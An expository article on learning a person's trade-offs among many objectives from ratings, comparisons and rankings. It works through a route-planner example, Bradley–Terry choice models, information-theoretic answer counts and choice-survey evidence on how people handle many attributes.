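# Eliciting preferences over many objectives from human feedback

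## Objectives, weights and the kinds of feedback people give

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions. It is harder when the person's goals conflict. Someone who runs a reservoir wants water for irrigation, power from the dam and no floods, but improving one usually makes another worse. A computer system that decides on this person's behalf has to learn how much each of these goals, or *objectives*, matters to them. It usually learns this from the person's judgements of whole options. The letter k stands for the number of objectives.

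Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with difficult choices, ask about *value trade-offs*, which Keeney (2002) defines in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. Market researchers have for decades used conjoint analysis, in which people repeatedly choose between made-up products and the researcher infers from their choices how much each feature mattered. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards, came to the subject later. Its researchers have mostly treated many objectives and human feedback as separate topics. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) set out to join the two in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*.

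### A route planner with four objectives

A planner that takes a person from home to the airport might judge routes by travel time, risk, cost and comfort, which gives k = 4 objectives. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, include reliability in a similar example, and Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, mention road surface and scenery. Some problems have many more objectives. Hayes and colleagues cite a discussion of about seventeen for the purchase of a single tank.

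The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states (where the car is, how heavy the traffic is), a set of actions (stay on this road, take the next exit), the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. With several objectives, the reward is a vector of k numbers, one for each objective. A stretch of toll road might have the reward (−10, −2, −3, −1), for ten minutes, two units of crash risk, three euros and one hard braking. The numbers are negative because the traveller wants less of each.

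A *policy* is a rule that says what the system does in each situation, such as "take the motorway, but leave it at the second exit if there is a jam ahead". Its *value vector* V lists what the policy brings on each objective, on average:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

r₀, r₁ and so on are the reward vectors of successive steps, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. The discount factor γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. For a trip that ends after an hour or two, it can be 1. Shao and colleagues illustrate the averaging with a trip to the airport. Driving takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours when there is an accident, while the subway always takes one hour. The drive's expected time is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 180 = 54 minutes, slightly less than the subway's. A traveller with a plane to catch may still prefer the subway, and a planner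 needs a further objective to account for this, such as the worst likely arrival time.

Minutes and euros are awkward to compare, so suppose the planner converts each total into a score from 0 to 10 on which more is always better. It scores risk as safety, and a high score for cost means a cheap route. Four policies then have these value vectors:

| Policy | Time | Safety | Cost | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
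| Toll road | 9 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Motorway | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Back roads | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| City streets | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The motorway dominates the city streets because it is just as safe and costs the same, but is faster and more comfortable. Someone who cares only about these four objectives has no reason to take the city streets. None of the other three policies dominates another. For example, the toll road is faster than the back roads but less safe, and the motorway is cheaper than the toll road but slower. These three form the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that no available policy dominates. In a realistic problem the front can be far too large for anyone to look through, as *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, and choosing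 from it requires information about the person.

### Utility functions and weights

That information takes the form of a *utility function* u, which turns a value vector into one number for how good it is in the person's eyes. Its simplest form is a weighted sum:

u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_kV_k

The numbers w₁ to w_k form the *weight vector*. Each weight is how much utility rises when the score on its objective rises by one point. By convention, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Utility can also be non-linear, for instance when no saving makes up for a risk above some limit.

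Three travellers with different weights would want three different routes:

| Traveller | Weights (time, safety, cost, comfort) | Toll road | Motorway | Back roads | City streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | **6.8** | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Cautious driver | 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 | **6.6** | 4.5 |
| Student | 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 5.7 | **6.5** | 5.7 | 4.4 |

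The weights also determine every value trade-off in Keeney's sense. For the commuter, one point of time is worth 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 points of cost.

### Why people rate and compare instead of stating weights

If the commuter could state the four weights, no further elicitation would be needed. The planner would put them into the formula, treat the result as an ordinary reward and compute the best policy by standard methods. Shao and colleagues acknowledge this but don't pursue it, because they think people find it hard to give such fine-grained information, especially for decisions that unfold over many steps.

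In practice, engineers often choose the weights themselves. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used published reward functions for self-driving cars to compare a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both totals for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher. Eight research teams told them how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had written down a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car's behaviour looked satisfactory. Hayes and colleagues object to this method even when it produces good results, because engineers then decide trade-offs that should be left to the people who have to live with the outcome.

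Asking those people for their weights brings a different problem, because a weight has no meaning apart from the scale of its objective. If every route to the airport cost between 10.00 and 10.50 euros and the planner stretched that range to a scale from 0 to 10, the weight for cost would have to shrink. People tend not to shrink it enough. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) illustrates the effect with a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and chooses between three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. With each attribute stretched to a scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest car wins with 7.0 points to 4.1 for the middle one, although it is the worst of the three in fuel economy and style and no better than the middle one in performance.

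Monat also reports Gregory Fischer's 1995 measurements of how much people adjust their weights to the range of the options, on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Statements of importance scored 0.12. Swing weighting, in which people judge how much it matters to move each attribute from its worst level to its best, scored 0.62, and questions about explicit trade-offs scored between 0.63 and 0.78. People adjusted their weights more when the question made them trade off one attribute against another. Monat would keep stated weights but set the end points of each scale at the best and worst values the person can imagine, rather than the best and worst on offer.

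Researchers dispute whether people know their own weights. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people make 14 choices between hypothetical schools and then say how much each of seven attributes had counted. Over four studies, the average correlation between the stated weights and those implied by the choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Measurement error explains some of the gap between these figures and a perfect correlation. In one study, simulated respondents who followed their stated weights exactly reached only 0.79, while real respondents reached 0.52. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a similar test with 100 choices and nine attributes and found much better self-knowledge, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for rented homes and 0.57 for films. About half of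 the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations for homes only to 0.75 and 0.82.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues correlated the nine weights within each person, so their figure is high when people know which attributes mattered more to them than others. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and correlated across people, which tests whether the people who say they care most about graduation rates actually do. People can do well on the first test and poorly on the second. In both experiments, people also described choices they had just made, and they would not have that help if a planner asked for weights before the first trip.

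*Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting* (Whichello, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of question directly by putting both to the same 459 diabetes patients, about glucose-monitoring devices with seven attributes. The patients found choosing between devices easier than swing weighting. Their choices made the most important attribute 14.9 times as important as the least important one, while swing weighting made it only 1.4 times as important. The study had no true weights to check against, so the wider spread is not necessarily more accurate. But a planner that relied on the nearly equal swing weights would have little basis for distinguishing one patient from another. The case for asking about whole options therefore rests more on ease, and on people's trouble with scales, than on any general ignorance of their own values.

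### Ratings, comparisons and rankings

A *rating* gives one option a single number. The commuter might rate the toll road "6.8", or more likely "7 out of 10". A *comparison* says which of two options is better. A *ranking* puts three or more options in order. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) tested a version of ranking in which the person starts with two options and then sorts each new one into the list.

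Zintgraf and colleagues prefer comparisons and rankings to ratings. They argue that numbers are an unnatural way to express how much one likes something, and that a person's ratings drift with mood and even with the weather, while the order of two options is more stable. Knox and colleagues likewise observe that people find it hard to score trips consistently but sometimes find it easy to say which of two is better. For example, it is easy to choose between a parked car and a crash, but hard to choose between the toll road and the motorway.

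Since people do not always answer hard questions the same way twice, a system that learns from comparisons needs a model of how answers vary. The standard choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate playing strengths in tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. In Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, food technology, marketing research and sport appear as the main uses of such methods; today engineers also use the model to train language models on human judgements. It makes the chance that a person prefers option A to option B depend only on the difference in utility:

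P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

For the commuter, the toll road has a utility of 6.8 and the back roads 5.4. The difference is 1.4, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)) is about 0.80, so the commuter picks the toll road over the back roads about four times out of five. The toll road's utility is only 0.3 higher than the motorway's, so the commuter picks it over the motorway about 57% of the time.

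*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding the same amount to every utility changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of utility. A planner that only has to find the best route doesn't need that level. Multiplying every utility by ten does change the probabilities, and the commuter would then choose the toll road over the motorway 95% of the time. The scale of the utilities therefore also reflects how consistently a person answers.

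The same idea extends to rankings. The person picks a favourite from the whole set, then from the options that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an option is proportional to e raised to its utility. The commuter has a 50% chance of ranking the toll road first among the three routes on the front, and then a 75% chance of ranking the motorway above the back roads. The chance of this full ranking is the product, about 38%.

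The model has limits even for a single person. It assumes one consistent order behind the answers, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also assumes that the person always chooses. Shao and colleagues allow the answer "indistinguishable" when two utilities are very close. Drago and colleagues add that a person may decline to choose because speed and safety conflict, and that designers commonly discard such answers.

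### One answer and k unknown weights

Suppose the commuter rates the toll road at exactly 6.8. With the weights in the order time, safety, cost and comfort, the planner has learned that

9w₁ + 6w₂ + 2w₃ + 7w₄ = 6.8

and it knows that the weights sum to 1. Those are two equations for four unknowns, and many weight vectors satisfy both. A retired traveller with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 would also rate the toll road at 6.8. The two want different things all the same. If the toll road closes, the commuter is better off on the motorway, by 6.5 to 5.4, and the retired traveller on the back roads, by 5.8 to 5.7.

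A comparison narrows the possibilities less sharply. If the commuter chooses the toll road over the motorway, and chooses without error, we learn only that w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₄ is greater than 4w₃. This rules out a very high weight on cost but leaves open how the remaining weight is divided between time, safety and comfort. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choice doesn't rule out even a very high weight on cost with certainty, because the commuter would choose the motorway 43% of the time. If the planner also considered reliability, scenery and road surface, there would be three more weights to find, but each answer would still be one number or one choice.

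## Why more objectives need more answers

A comparison has two possible answers, whether the options differ on two objectives or on twenty. Each answer therefore gives the planner at most one *bit*, the information in a yes-or-no reply when both replies are equally likely. With more objectives, the planner needs more information to learn the person's preferences, so each answer provides a smaller share of that information.

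### Counting the answers

With k objectives, k−1 ratios completely describe a person's weights. If cost is the reference objective, these ratios are the value trade-offs between cost and each of the other objectives. For the cautious driver, a point of safety is worth 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.67 points of cost.

Suppose the planner starts with a range of 0 to 4 for this ratio. It offers two routes that are equally fast and comfortable. The first is one point safer, and the second is two points cheaper. The driver takes the cheaper one, so the ratio is below 2. In the next three questions, the cheaper route saves 1, 1.5 and then 1.75 points. The driver chooses the safer route twice and then the cheaper one, which puts the ratio between 1.5 and 1.75. Each answer halves the range, so four answers reduce it to a sixteenth of its original width.

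Doing the same for every ratio takes 4(k−1) answers:

| Objectives (k) | Ratios to find | Answers, none wrong | Answers, 20% wrong (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | about 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | about 43 |
| 10 | 9 | 36 | about 130 |
| 20 | 19 | 76 | about 270 |

If every combination of ratios is equally likely at the start, no other set of comparisons can guarantee the same precision with fewer answers. The planner has to tell 16^(k−1) combinations apart, and N answers with two possible values can form only 2^N patterns, so N must be at least 4(k−1). This minimum grows linearly with k, even though the number of combinations grows exponentially. For k = 10, 36 answers pick out one of about 69 billion combinations.

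The last column allows for mistakes. If a person answers wrongly with probability p, at random, the most that an answer can carry is

1 + p log₂ p + (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits

For p = 0.2 this is 0.278 bits, so ten objectives need at least 36 / 0.278 ≈ 130 answers. Simple methods need many more. For example, a planner could ask each of the 36 questions 21 times and take the majority answer. This would give it a 97% chance of getting all 36 right, but it would take 756 answers, and the person's errors would have to be independent each time a question is repeated.

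An error rate of 20% is also optimistic for the last few questions. A question that halves an already narrow range always compares options of nearly equal value, like the commuter's toll road and motorway. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the commuter favours the motorway in 43% of answers. If we count these as errors, each answer to this question provides at most 0.016 bits. The planner can reduce errors by making the differences between the options larger. Five points of safety against ten points of cost tests the same ratio as one point against two, but the difference in utility is five times as large, so the cautious driver answers correctly 62% of the time instead of 52%. The ends of the scale limit how large the differences can be.

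These counts keep the error rate the same for every k. If people also make more mistakes when options differ in more ways, the true counts rise faster with k.

### The share of uncertainty that one answer removes

A second calculation gives the falling share directly. The planner starts by treating the k weights as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, each with variance 1. This allows negative weights and drops the rule that they sum to 1, but it makes the arithmetic exact. The variances add up to k, which is the average squared distance between the planner's best guess and the person's true weights.

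Now the person compares two options without error. Let d be the list of k differences between their scores, and |d| its length. The choice reveals whether the sum d₁w₁ + … + d_kw_k is positive. Dividing the sum by |d| doesn't change its sign, so the planner learns the sign of

z = (d₁w₁ + … + d_kw_k) / |d|

and nothing else. As a combination of independent normal variables with squared coefficients that sum to 1, z is itself standard normal. Suppose it is positive. Its mean is then

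E[z | z > 0] = 2 ∫₀^∞ z φ(z) dz = 2φ(0) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

where φ is the standard normal density. The mean of z² is still 1, because a square doesn't depend on the sign. The variance of z is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so it falls from 1 to 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36.

In the k−1 directions at right angles to d, the weights are independent of z, and the answer leaves their variance at 1 each. The total drops from k to k − 2/π. One answer has removed this share of it:

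2 / (πk)

One answer removes 32% of the variance for two objectives, 16% for four, 6.4% for ten and 3.2% for twenty. The share falls because the amount removed is always 0.64, while the total variance grows with the number of objectives. If the planner asks k questions in k directions at right angles to each other, it removes 64% of the variance for any k, but it needs one answer per objective.

If a fraction p of the answers are wrong, the share of the variance that the first answer removes is multiplied by (1−2p)². When 20% of answers are wrong, this factor is 0.36, and with ten objectives the first answer removes only 2.3% of the variance.

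### Ranking many options

A planner might care less about the weights themselves than about ranking the available options correctly. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how many comparisons this takes. They treat each of n options as a point in k-dimensional space and the person's ideal as another point. The person prefers whichever option is closer to the ideal. The planner knows where the options are but not where the ideal is. Weighted sums are the limiting case in which the ideal point is extremely far away.

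Without such a structure, 100 options could come in 100! different orders, and it would take at least 525 comparisons to find the right one. The structure makes most of these orders impossible. Every pair of options divides the space into the points nearer to one and the points nearer to the other. All these divisions together cut the space into regions, and each region corresponds to one ranking. The number of regions grows like n^(2k). Since an answer carries at most one bit, the number of comparisons has to grow at least in proportion to

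log₂ n^(2k) = 2k log₂ n

For 100 options, counting the regions exactly gives a minimum of 24 comparisons in two dimensions and about 100 in ten. For weighted sums, the exponent is slightly smaller, but the growth with k is the same. The saving disappears when there are few options and many dimensions, because all n! orders are possible if n is at most k+1.

In one dimension, a planner can reach this minimum by binary search. With two or more dimensions it sometimes can't, because the ideal point may lie in a region with n−1 borders. The ranking across each border differs in a single comparison, so the planner can rule it out only by asking about that comparison. The person then has to answer at least n−1 questions, or 99 instead of 24 for 100 options.

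Choosing the questions at random is worse still. Every region has at least k borders, and the random selection must include the question for each one. If it includes half of the 4,950 possible questions about 100 options, the chance of covering k particular borders is about one in four for two dimensions and one in a thousand for ten. A 50% chance with ten dimensions would require more than 90% of the questions.

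Jamieson and Nowak avoid most of this waste by skipping every comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones. Their algorithm takes the options in random order and compares each new one with those it has already ranked. Once it has ranked m options, the region that contains the ideal point is usually tiny. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance that earlier answers don't settle a given comparison with the next option is at most proportional to k/m². There are m such comparisons, so roughly k/m of them need an answer. Over all the options, the average total grows in proportion to k log n, as the minimum does. In simulations with 100 random points and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum number of answers.

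They also tried a version for people who give the same wrong answer when asked again, which settles each doubtful comparison by a vote among related ones. They tested it on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were. The algorithm needed answers to 14.5% of the possible comparisons when it placed the signals in two dimensions, and 18.5% in three. Its rankings differed from the human judgements on about 30% of pairs. Most of that error came from representing the judgements in so few dimensions, since even a map fitted to all the similarity data differed on more than 20%.

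A planner that needs only the best route can stop before it has a full ranking.

### Estimating weights from inconsistent answers

When answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, no finite number of them pins down the weights exactly, and the useful quantity is how fast the estimate improves. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the standard method, *maximum likelihood*, which picks the weights that would have made the observed answers most probable. After N comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

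error ≤ C √((k + log(1/δ)) / N)

The error here is the typical gap between the estimated and true difference in utility over the pairs the person compared. Ignoring the small term with δ, the squared error grows with k/N, so doubling the number of objectives requires twice as many answers for the same accuracy, and halving the error requires four times as many. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, give k/N as the best rate any method can guarantee when nothing more is known about the weights, so a better algorithm would not remove the dependence on k.

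The constant C includes a factor of 1/(q(1−q)), where q is the probability of the most lopsided choice that the analysis allows. The product q(1−q) is 0.16 for a choice that goes 80 to 20, but only 0.01 for one that goes 99 to 1. When people almost always pick the same option, we can tell from their answers which one they prefer, but not much about how strongly. Adding objectives on which one option is clearly better can therefore raise the number of answers needed by increasing C as well as k.

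The formula measures error only over the kinds of difference that appeared in the questions. If no two routes in the questions differed in comfort, the error could be close to zero even though the weight on comfort was a guess. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which a policy chosen as if the maximum likelihood estimate were correct has an average *regret* of at least 0.1, however many answers there are. Regret is the utility a person loses because the chosen policy is not the best one for them. They propose judging each policy by the lowest utility that is plausible given the answers, which steers the system away from options the answers give little information about. With this method, the regret in their example shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

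They prove that, even with good coverage, no method can guarantee a regret that falls faster than √(k/N) when there are more than six features. Good coverage also becomes harder to achieve with more objectives, because the questions have to vary in k independent directions.

### What a rating adds

A rating can take more than two values, so it can carry more than one bit. Suppose the commuter rates all four routes exactly:

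9w₁ + 6w₂ + 2w₃ + 7w₄ = 6.8

8w₁ + 4w₂ + 6w₃ + 5w₄ = 6.5

4w₁ + 7w₂ + 7w₃ + 6w₄ = 5.4

3w₁ + 4w₂ + 6w₃ + 4w₄ = 3.9

The only solution is the commuter's true weight vector (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1). In general, k exact ratings determine k weights as long as the value vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The rule that weights sum to 1 can usually replace one of the ratings. So each additional objective requires one more rating, even when the ratings are perfect.

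Real ratings are not exact, and small errors can greatly change the estimated weights. Suppose the commuter rounds to the nearest half point and gives ratings of 7, 6.5, 5.5 and 4. No rating is off by more than 0.2, yet the solution for the weights becomes roughly (0.44, 0.08, 0.18, 0.31). The weight on comfort has tripled. The new weights imply that the commuter would give up almost four points of safety for one of comfort, when the true figure is half a point.

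Even with two objectives, a small rating error can distort the estimated weights when the options' value vectors are nearly parallel. Suppose a traveller with weights of 0.6 for time and 0.4 for cost rates two routes, and the first rating is 0.1 too high. The first route scores 6 for time and 4 for cost. If the second scores 4 and 6, the planner's estimate of the time weight is off by only 0.03. If the second scores 6.2 and 4, the estimates are 0.1 for time and 1.18 for cost. The planner then has to infer the time weight from the difference between the two ratings, which should be 0.12 but is only 0.02 because of the error. Existing roads often cause this problem because fast roads tend to be comfortable too.

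Gao, Yu and House (2009), in *Using Choice Experiments to Estimate Consumer Valuation*, give the general formula for a linear model:

Var(ŵ) = σ² (XᵀX)⁻¹

Here ŵ is the estimated weight vector, σ² is the variance of the rating errors, and X is a table with one row of scores for each rated option. When rows are nearly parallel, the entries of the inverse become very large. In the ideal design, with standardised scores spread evenly and independently, each weight has a variance of σ²/N after N ratings. The squared error summed over all k weights is kσ²/N.

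This is the same k/N as for comparisons. Yao and colleagues likewise find that learning from comparisons has error rates of the same order as learning from noisy numerical measurements, although each comparison has only two possible answers. Ratings can reduce the number of answers needed by a constant factor, but they don't change how that number grows. A rating on a ten-point scale carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the 36 bits for ten objectives would take at least 11 ratings. Noise can eliminate the advantage of ratings. If the errors are normally distributed and vary as much as the utilities that the planner considers possible, a rating carries only half a bit.

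### Simulations with more criteria

The formulas describe the best possible or the worst case, and simulations show how particular methods perform in between. In *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion*, Baak, Goerigk and Hartisch (2022) varied the number of criteria from 2 to 15. Ordered weighted averaging assigns weights by rank, with one weight for the worst outcome, whichever criterion it falls on, another for the second worst, and so on. Their simulated decision maker chose 20 out of 40 items on 16 occasions. One method learned only from these 16 selections, and another learned from 1, 5, 10 or 20 pairwise comparisons per occasion, up to 320 in all.

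With more criteria, the estimated weights tended to be further from the true ones, and the recommended selections tended to differ more from the best ones. But the method that learned from whole selections lost accuracy more slowly, and its error in the weights even fell when there were many criteria. This may be partly because a selection can carry much more information than a comparison. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 items out of 40, so one selection could in principle carry up to 37 bits. The way error was measured probably also contributed, because weights that sum to 1 get smaller on average as their number grows, which shrinks the distance between two typical weight vectors. The quality of the recommendations is therefore a safer guide than the error in the weights, and it tended to get worse with more criteria.

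Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether surveys with more product attributes give worse estimates because people tire or for purely statistical reasons, so they simulated shoppers who never tire. Each shopper chose between two products with 2 to 5 attributes, and the random variation in utility stayed the same regardless of the number of attributes. The researchers then estimated how much the shoppers would pay for each attribute by dividing its weight by the weight on price. They combined four ways of composing the questions with three sample sizes (about 250, 500 and 1,000 choices) and two forms of utility function, and ran each combination 500 times.

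The errors were generally largest with five attributes, so at least some of the difficulty is statistical. With one common way of composing the questions, however, the errors peaked at four attributes. For one of the utility functions, a design that varied the attributes systematically did best with two attributes, while randomly drawn questions did best with four and five. More choices reduced the error in every case.

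*Simulation study to determine the impact of different design features* (Vanniyasingam et al., 2016) covers the widest range of attributes, with 3,204 designs for choice surveys that had 2 to 20 attributes and 2 to 20 questions. The study calculated, without simulating any answers, each design's *relative D-efficiency*, which compares the precision of its estimates with that of an ideal design in which all levels of the attributes appear equally often and in all combinations. Efficiency fell with more attributes or more levels per attribute, and rose when each question offered more alternatives. Adding questions helped up to a point, but efficiency could level off below 100%.

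This loss comes on top of the k/N rate. Relative D-efficiency averages over the weights, so a perfect design scores 100% with either 2 or 20 attributes, even though 20 attributes leave far more to estimate. Adding attributes to a survey of fixed length therefore gives it more weights to estimate and also moves its questions further from the ideal set for estimating them.

### Sparse weights and good guesses

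All of these counts assume that any weight could matter and that the planner knows little in advance. Often neither is true. Yao and colleagues observe that someone buying a phone may care about its price, camera and interface and hardly at all about dozens of other features. If only s of the k weights differ from zero, the best achievable squared error falls from the order of k/N to the order of

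s log(k/s) / N

The planner doesn't have to know which weights are zero. It has to find out, and the logarithm is the price of finding out.

If only 3 of 20 objectives matter, there are 1,140 possible sets of three, and identifying the right one takes about 10 bits. The two ratios between the three weights take another 8, for a total of about 18 error-free answers instead of 76. If a single objective decides everything, as it did for about half of the people choosing homes in the experiment by Morris and colleagues, 5 answers are enough.

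The method with the best guarantee fits the model separately for every possible set of s objectives. A computer can do this for 20 objectives by trying all 1,140 sets of three. But language models describe each response by thousands of features, which makes too many sets to try, so Yao and colleagues regard the method as a theoretical benchmark. For larger problems, they add a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes small weights to zero. This comes close to the best rate if the compared options vary enough in different directions. Otherwise, they can guarantee only a squared error of order √(s log k / N), which falls much more slowly as answers accumulate.

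Knowledge about people in general helps in the same way. If the planner already knows each ratio to within a quarter of its range, two of the four halvings are unnecessary, and ten objectives take 18 answers instead of 36. Knowing the order of importance of ten objectives provides up to 22 bits, since there are about 3.6 million possible orders. If every traveller were a commuter, a cautious driver or a student, two comparisons would be enough to identify a traveller's type for any k. Only the student prefers the motorway to the toll road, and of the other two, only the commuter prefers the motorway to the back roads.

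But a wrong assumption can lead the planner to choose a worse route. Like the cautious driver, the retired traveller prefers both the toll road and the back roads to the motorway. The planner would therefore choose the back roads, which are worth a point less to this traveller than the toll road. Gao and colleagues report a similar pattern from earlier research on choice surveys, where designs based on accurate prior information gave the most precise estimates, while designs based on poor information usually did worse than those that used none.

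## How people judge options that differ in many ways

The counts so far are based on the assumption that a person's answers are equally reliable for any number of objectives. But someone who compares two routes on eight objectives has sixteen scores to read, and may guess the answer or skip some of the scores. Guessing makes the answers noisier, so the planner needs more of them. Skipping scores can make the estimated weights wrong no matter how many answers the planner collects. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from the choice surveys used in conjoint analysis, which are also called *discrete choice experiments*. The attributes in these surveys, such as the price of a medicine or the crust of a pizza, correspond to the planner's objectives.

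### Consistency with more attributes

Researchers measure how consistent choices are with a *scale factor* λ, which multiplies every difference in utility in the Bradley–Terry model. With λ = 1, the model is unchanged, and the commuter picks the toll road over the back roads 80% of the time. This falls to 74% with λ = 0.75 and 50% with λ = 0. When choices are close, the number of answers needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/λ², so a fall in λ from 1 to 0.75 means almost 80% more answers are needed. Changing λ doesn't change the ratios between weights, so people can become less consistent while their estimated *willingness to pay* (the weight of an attribute divided by the weight of one unit of money) stays the same.

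Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, tested this in Chile with choices between journeys described by 3 to 6 attributes. They also varied the number of options, the number of questions, and the number and range of levels of each attribute. All five features affected how consistently people chose, but the researchers found no systematic effect on willingness to pay. Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller (2015), in *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, used a similar design with 4 to 7 attributes. Every feature again affected how variable the choices were. Correcting for this did not significantly change willingness to pay, but people were more likely to abandon the survey when it had more attributes.

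Later researchers have interpreted these results in opposite ways. Some conclude that extra attributes do not reduce consistency, whereas *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity* (Jonker, Donkers and colleagues, 2018) cites the Chilean experiment when listing fewer attributes among the standard ways to make choices easier. A British follow-up, *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues, 2010), supports the first interpretation. It found that people coped adequately with many attributes, and that some of the more complex designs produced a higher scale factor.

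Neither the Chilean nor the environmental experiment is a good test of what happens when k grows, because both added attributes by splitting existing ones. Caussade and colleagues split total travel time into time in free-flowing traffic and time in congestion. Meyerhoff and colleagues split overall biodiversity into biodiversity in forests and in the rest of the landscape. A traveller can add 20 minutes of free-flowing traffic to 10 minutes of congestion and answer much as before, but can't add minutes to a separate attribute such as crash risk in the same way.

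Islam, Louviere and Burke (2007), in *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments*, varied which attributes students saw in descriptions of pizzas or fruit juices. The students read one description at a time and said whether they would buy the product. Every description gave the brand and price. Seven other attributes, such as delivery time for pizzas or the percentage of real fruit for juices, were present or absent in 32 combinations for each product, and 18 students answered 32 questions about each combination. Leaving out any of the seven pizza attributes made the choices more consistent, and the same was true for six of the seven juice attributes.

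However, their measure combines one person's inconsistency with disagreement between people. If half the students like a thick crust and half dislike it, information about the crust makes the group harder to predict, even if every student answers consistently. When a planner learns one traveller's weights, only that traveller's own inconsistency matters.

Louviere and Islam, in *To Include or Exclude Attributes in Choice Experiments*, used the same kind of design with 1,152 people online and report the opposite result, that choices varied least when people saw all the attributes. They don't analyze this finding in detail, but a plausible reason is that people become less certain about what an option is worth when they notice that something important is missing, as Islam and colleagues explain.

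Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, in *Beyond the breaking point*, ran pre-registered experiments in which people chose between hypothetical candidates for the US Senate or between hotel rooms. They identified attributes that people did not associate with the ones of interest, then varied how many of these they added. The main estimates were generally stable, and *satisficing*, which means settling for a passable answer instead of thinking the question through, increased only modestly. But these estimates are averages over many people, which can hide changes in opposite directions, so their stability is less reassuring for a planner that serves one person than for a pollster.

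Some people respond to a demanding survey by not answering. Watson, Becker and de Bekker-Grob (2017), in *Discrete Choice Experiment Response Rates*, compared response rates across published health surveys. Their analysis included 64 postal surveys with an average response rate of 50.4%, according to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist. Surveys with five or more attributes had lower response rates than those with two to four. Response rates did not consistently fall as the number of questions rose, since surveys with eight questions had lower rates than both shorter and longer ones.

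That odd result shows the weakness of comparing separate surveys, which differ in many other ways. Becker, in *Improving response rates to discrete choice experiments*, points out that researchers who know one part of a survey is hard may simplify another part to compensate. The dropout figures from Meyerhoff and colleagues are better evidence that more attributes put people off, because the researchers set the number of attributes in that experiment.

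### What people look at

In *Lost in the crowd*, Spinks and Mortimer (2016) used a camera-equipped screen to record where people looked as they chose between a conventional medicine, a complementary medicine and neither. They had usable recordings from 32 staff and doctoral students at an Australian university. Each person answered four questions about joint pain and four about insomnia, with 3 to 8 attributes per question. They counted an attribute as seen if the person's eyes rested on it at least once for either medicine.

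| Attributes in the question | Saw all of them, joint pain | Saw all of them, insomnia |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | 78% |
| 5 | 63% | – |
| 6 | – | 56% |
| 8 | 53% | 50% |

Half the participants saw the questions in order of increasing complexity and half in the reverse order. Both groups missed more attributes in the longer questions, so fatigue doesn't explain the pattern. The number of attributes in a question was a better predictor of how many a person missed than age, education, time of day or previous use of such medicines.

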